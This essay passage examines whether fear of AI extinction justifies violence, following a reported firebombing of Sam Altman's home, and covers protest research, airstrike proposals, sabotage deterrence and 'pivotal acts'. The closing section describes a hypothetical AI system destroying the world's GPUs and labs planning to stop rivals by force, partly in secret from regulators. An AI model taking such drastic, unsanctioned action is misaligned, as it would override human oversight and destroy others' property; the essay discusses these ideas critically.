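FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* reported that federal authorities were calling the attack domestic terrorism. But the US attorney, Craig Missakian, had said in his written statement that he would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is poor evidence of what a belief in extinction leads mentally well people to do.

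AI safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had joined its open chat forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages but had no role in the group. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator had warned him about one message. PauseAI argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act on those fears.

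Stop AI, the group that blocks OpenAI's doors, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that Stop AI also said it had removed its co-founders the year before over "provocative statements regarding violence." The movement's record on violence is therefore good but not perfect.

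Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that violence "cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement". Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified and asked people to calm their rhetoric. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed with him and objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

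Some violence over AI has motives other than fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". Some early reports overstated the danger to Altman. Two days after the firebomb, police arrested two people over a gunshot near his home that a local newspaper called an apparent second attack. Mowshowitz reports in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

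### The argument from extinction to violence

Set out in full, the accusation against people who fear extinction is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops its development.
2. Harming a few people is right if nothing else can save everyone.
3. Lawful methods will fail, and violence against AI developers would work.
4. Therefore, anyone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone should support violence.

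Critics of the AI safety movement mostly use this argument in reverse. They find the conclusion monstrous and infer that the fear of extinction must be unfounded, or that people who express it are dangerous or insincere. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a factual claim isn't false just because someone might use it to justify violence. Whether people can control a superintelligence depends on the technology.

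He then argues against the third premise. Under the all-or-nothing model, a ban has to work everywhere, and the industry would quickly replace any person or company it lost. He asks critics whether, if they read that police had arrested him for attacking an AI company's headquarters, they would conclude that nobody would ever build superintelligence. He writes that a parent whose child has cancer might be desperate enough to do anything, but killing puppies would not cure the child, however certain the diagnosis.

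One commenter on the essay thinks this comparison would not persuade a potential attacker, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while AI executives help drive the race. An attacker may hope to gain time by removing one executive or frightening the rest. The point that someone else would replace the executive is a good answer to the first hope but a weaker one to the second, since fear could in principle affect a whole industry.

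Yudkowsky's other argument applies better to that case. He says that factions that turn to violence lose the sympathy of the public and of politicians, whose support a ban needs. In an earlier example, each year had a 20% chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence and a 5% chance of an agreement that prevents one, which made the overall chance of catastrophe 80%. If attacks frightened the industry into slowing by 1%, the yearly danger would fall to 19.8%. But if they also cut the yearly chance of an agreement from 5% to 4%, the overall risk would rise to 83%. The attacks would lower the overall risk only if they reduced the yearly chance of an agreement by less than 1% of its value, leaving it above 4.95%.

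Some supporters of faster AI development have taunted people who fear extinction for not being violent. Yudkowsky treats the taunts as evidence for his view that violence wouldn't help those people's cause, since nobody would goad opponents into doing something that helped that cause. The taunts are weak evidence at best, because people also post them without thinking about strategy.

He also draws a parallel with 1945, when many people expected that nuclear weapons would eventually destroy their families if every country got them. They worked for agreements to limit the spread of the weapons instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, which would have left every government's incentives unchanged.

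### Is the restraint only tactical?

Critics object that someone who opposes violence because it wouldn't work seems to admit that they would support it if it did. Mowshowitz calls this objection perhaps the worst argument of all. He says almost everyone already agrees that political violence is immoral, so people who argue that it is also useless are adding a point that isn't obvious. He himself believes such violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

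He is right that giving one reason doesn't imply having no others. But the critics' question deserves an answer, because someone whose only objection was tactical might change their mind after reading one study of successful riots. There are at least three other reasons for restraint, some of which depend more on consequences than others.

People have a right not to be killed or burned out of their homes, even when others would benefit. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others who need organs. Many philosophers who accept such rights think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and no threat puts more lives at stake than extinction. Morality and law also allow people to use force in defence of others.

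That permission is narrow because it normally requires an imminent and wrongful threat, and force that is necessary and proportionate to stop it. An AI researcher poses no imminent threat that the law would recognise, experts dispute whether the work is a threat at all, and people can still oppose it by voting, campaigning and suing. The requirement that force be necessary does make its effectiveness relevant again. Someone who thinks the right is absolute doesn't need this reply, because they already reject the second premise.

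A further reason is that people are poor judges of when they have found an exception. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave humans minds that readily invent noble reasons for seizing power or hurting rivals, so a person who concludes that murder would serve the greater good should suspect the reasoning. Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 because he was sure that modern technology was ruining humanity. People who fear AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, which should make any one of them less certain.

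The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some error. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see this and hold back, but the one who most overestimates its value may go ahead.

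Suppose each member of a movement independently has a 99.9% chance of correctly judging that an attack would do harm. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one person gets it wrong is about 10%. In a group of 1,000 it is 63%, and in a group of 10,000 a mistake is practically certain. A movement that grows large enough will therefore probably include someone who thinks violence is justified, even if nearly all its members reason well.

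Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group in such cases. Someone considering violence should conclude that they are probably wrong if almost everyone with the same fears and information rejects it. This rule could also discourage a lone whistleblower who happens to be right. But a killing is irreversible, while others can check a whistleblower's claims and ignore them if they are wrong.

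The arguments from the unilateralist's curse and from the fallibility of human judgement are both about consequences, since they warn that someone who turns to violence has probably misjudged its effects. Only the argument from rights would still apply to someone who somehow knew that violence would work.

People who accept all this can still differ on how to talk about AI risk. Mowshowitz wants everyone to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe it. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepts that leaders must ask their supporters to stay peaceful, but argues that society can't let how a disturbed person might react decide which dangers people may discuss. The two positions are compatible, because someone can say AI may kill everyone without calling its developers murderers.

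### What studies of violent movements found

Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolence but gives no figures. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. More people will join a march or a strike than an armed band, and soldiers are more reluctant to fire on marchers and strikers.

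But people do not choose their methods at random. Suppose that any campaign, violent or not, has a 70% chance of defeating a weak government and a 20% chance of defeating a strong one. If two-thirds of nonviolent campaigns but only one in eight violent ones face weak governments, nonviolent campaigns succeed 53% of the time and violent ones 26%, even though the method makes no difference. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for several features of the governments and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but nobody can measure everything that leads a movement to take up arms.

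The data on past campaigns are also incomplete. They cover large campaigns, so a peaceful movement that collapsed after a few small meetings may not appear. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent included some rioting. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots, like peaceful protests, were associated with political liberalisation in undemocratic countries. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that winners tend to hide or excuse their own violence. The commenter also says that few researchers want to write a paper showing that violence works, and few reviewers want to approve one.

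Both nonviolent and violent revolutions have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones.

A campaign to regulate an industry in a democracy is very different from a revolution, and a lone attack is even more so. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) offers a closer comparison. He examined 28 groups that the US government listed as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst. Governments are more likely to list groups that remain hostile to them, so this sample may leave out some that succeeded and became respectable.

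Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Newspapers covered these protests as a civil rights issue, especially when police attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder.

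Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the violence from its causes. Riots broke out in many cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer broke out where it rained. Rain in April should have no direct effect on votes in November, so a difference in voting between wet and dry places probably reflects the riots. He estimated that violent protest moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

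The range is wide, and the method fails if rainy places differed from dry ones in another way that affected the vote. Riots also do not always produce a backlash. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Many of those voters lived near the rioters or sympathised with their complaints. An attack on an AI executive's family home has no similar community of supporters.

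A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read about protest movements. Nonviolence increased support for a cause by about 0.25 standard deviations, while violence reduced it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect. After reviewing such research, one commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40% confident that it backfires. The evidence that violence fails to help is much stronger than the evidence that it always does harm. Showing that it fails to help is enough to defeat the argument for violence, because that argument depends on violence working.

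### Lawful force and the airstrike proposal

Yudkowsky is not a pacifist. He wants a law against building superintelligence and accepts that every law ultimately rests on force. It matters to him that people can predict lawful force and avoid it. A citizen who pays taxes knows that the police won't come for them, but nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might throw a firebomb. He hopes Altman will never have to fear anything worse than the state enforcing the same ban on him as on everyone else.

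A commenter objects that states can be unpredictable too, and that a group outside the state can sometimes be more faithful to the law than the state is. Parliament, for example, claimed to be defending established law when it fought Charles I. The government's June 2026 letter about Fable 5 was a mild example of unpredictable state power. By Anthropic's account, the letter explained little, so other companies could not learn from it what to avoid, which made it a poor model for a ban by Yudkowsky's test.

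Eliezer Yudkowsky's most controversial proposal is that countries should be willing to use force against other countries to stop dangerous AI development. In March 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that a moratorium on large training runs would have to be worldwide. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that preventing extinction from AI should take priority over preventing a nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of one.

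Opponents shortened Yudkowsky's proposal to "bombing data centres" or even "nuking" them. He calls those quotations fabricated. He wanted states to use conventional weapons, after diplomacy had failed, to protect a ban that was already working, and says he was never encouraging individuals to attack anything. He mentioned airstrikes partly because countries ignore treaties that nobody enforces. He also argues that clear threats can prevent wars. By one account, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness.

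Under the 1969 Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United Nations Charter forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Bombing a non-member's data centre would therefore ordinarily be an act of war, even if the treaty's members had clearly announced it. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

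The table compares some uses of force by Yudkowsky's test and by the target's consent.

| Use of force | Could the target foresee and avoid it? | Had the target accepted the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An individual attacks an AI executive | No | No |
| Police close an illegal data centre | Yes, if the law is clear | Yes, as far as citizens accept their country's laws |
| Treaty members strike a member that cheats | Yes, if the treaty provides for it | Yes |
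| Treaty members strike a country that never joined | Yes, if they give a clear warning | No |

The Security Council could make a strike on a non-member lawful by declaring superintelligence a threat to peace. It might do so against a small state, but it could not authorise force against the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, because each has a veto. Some of these five are among the countries most able to build superintelligence.

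Supporters of enforcement can reply that legality matters less than survival. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the great powers warn it and then, if necessary, bomb the site. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since its leaders know that would end badly for them.

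If a strike on a data centre has a 1% chance of provoking a war that kills 100 million people, it kills a million people on average. The strike saves more lives than it takes, on average, if the data centre would otherwise have more than a one in 8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. If the target is a great power and the strike has a 20% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion, it kills 400 million people on average. The data centre's chance of causing extinction must then be above 5% for the strike to save more lives than it takes.

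These calculations assume that the spies are right about the building and that the strike ends the danger. They also rely on the same reasoning as the attacker's, that a limited harm now prevents an enormous one later. The difference is that several governments would have to examine the evidence, warn the target and answer for the result. Much of that protection would be lost if one frightened leader could order the strike alone.

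### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for states to restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. States can therefore expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

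The threatened steps would escalate from spying on the rival project to covertly disrupting it and, only if that failed, openly attacking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that a strike need not kill many civilians. They think this mutual deterrence already largely exists, since each great power's AI projects are vulnerable to attack by the others.

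Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require trust. Each government acts out of self-interest, with means it already has. Mutual vulnerability might also make inspections more appealing, because a state that can prove its data centres are harmless is less likely to lose them. Under deterrence, both sides could carry out the sabotage that Greenblatt's Plan B reserves for the United States.

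MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, states would have to act before a rival reached superintelligence, based on a judgement of how close it was. There is no agreed test for this, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects surprising abilities to appear after small improvements.

The sabotage must also be likely to work. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points, staying out at zero, and having its project wrecked by rivals at minus 20. It will race unless it thinks sabotage has more than an 83% chance of succeeding. Past sabotage has been less reliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran had replaced them within about a year. The political scientist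 Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's 1981 strike pushed Iraq from a drifting nuclear programme into a determined secret one.

A similar reaction would undermine a later treaty. Governments that expected sabotage would bury or disperse their data centres, which would make them much harder to inspect. False alarms are also dangerous. If there were a 3% chance each year that one state attacked because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed, the chance of at least one such attack within 20 years would be 46%.

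MAIM also deters only a state that tries to pull ahead. If American and Chinese companies approached superintelligence at the same pace, both governments might see no reason to strike, though people who expect any superintelligence to escape control would consider the two projects equally dangerous.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single drastic step meant to end the danger for good. The idea comes from Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, who long doubted that governments would act in time. They reasoned that if one careful team built a powerful AI system that followed instructions, other teams would build uncontrollable ones within months, so the careful team would have to use its system to stop everyone else.

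In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He said this was a rough illustration of the scale required, not his actual proposal. His later objection to individual violence would not apply to a pivotal act, because it would work everywhere at once. But the act would fail his test for lawful force, because the people whose property it destroyed would have had no rule to obey.

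Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI, argued against planning a pivotal act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments* (2022). He was concerned with how the intention affects an organisation years before it has the power to carry out the act, and did not discuss whether an emergency could ever justify one.

He argues that a laboratory planning to shut down all its rivals by force gives its own staff reason to distrust one another, since any of them might one day control the system that does it. Outsiders have even more reason for alarm, and rival companies and governments that learn of the plan will hurry to build powerful AI first or try to stop the laboratory. The plan therefore makes the race it was meant to end more dangerous. Keeping it secret would require the laboratory to deceive the regulators and partners whose trust it needs.

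Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts is missing a step. Even if the world must stop dangerous AI projects, it does not follow that the people who build the first safe system must be the ones who stop them. They could show governments what the technology can do and leave enforcement to public authorities. In a second essay that year, he recommended thinking about a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions each contribute to the change.

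The main reply is that governments may not respond even to a clear demonstration. That fear was reasonable in 2022. Since then, the breach at Hugging Face has led lawmakers to propose a ban on superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI within a year could still think Critch's process is too slow.

Haste would also make a pivotal act dangerous, because a team would have to be sure its system was safe before giving it so much power. If five teams each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly judging their system safe, the chance that at least one would make that mistake is 67%. In trying to save the world, that team could then give power to an uncontrollable system. Yudkowsky now argues for law instead, and writes that any other kind of force "does not solve the problem".
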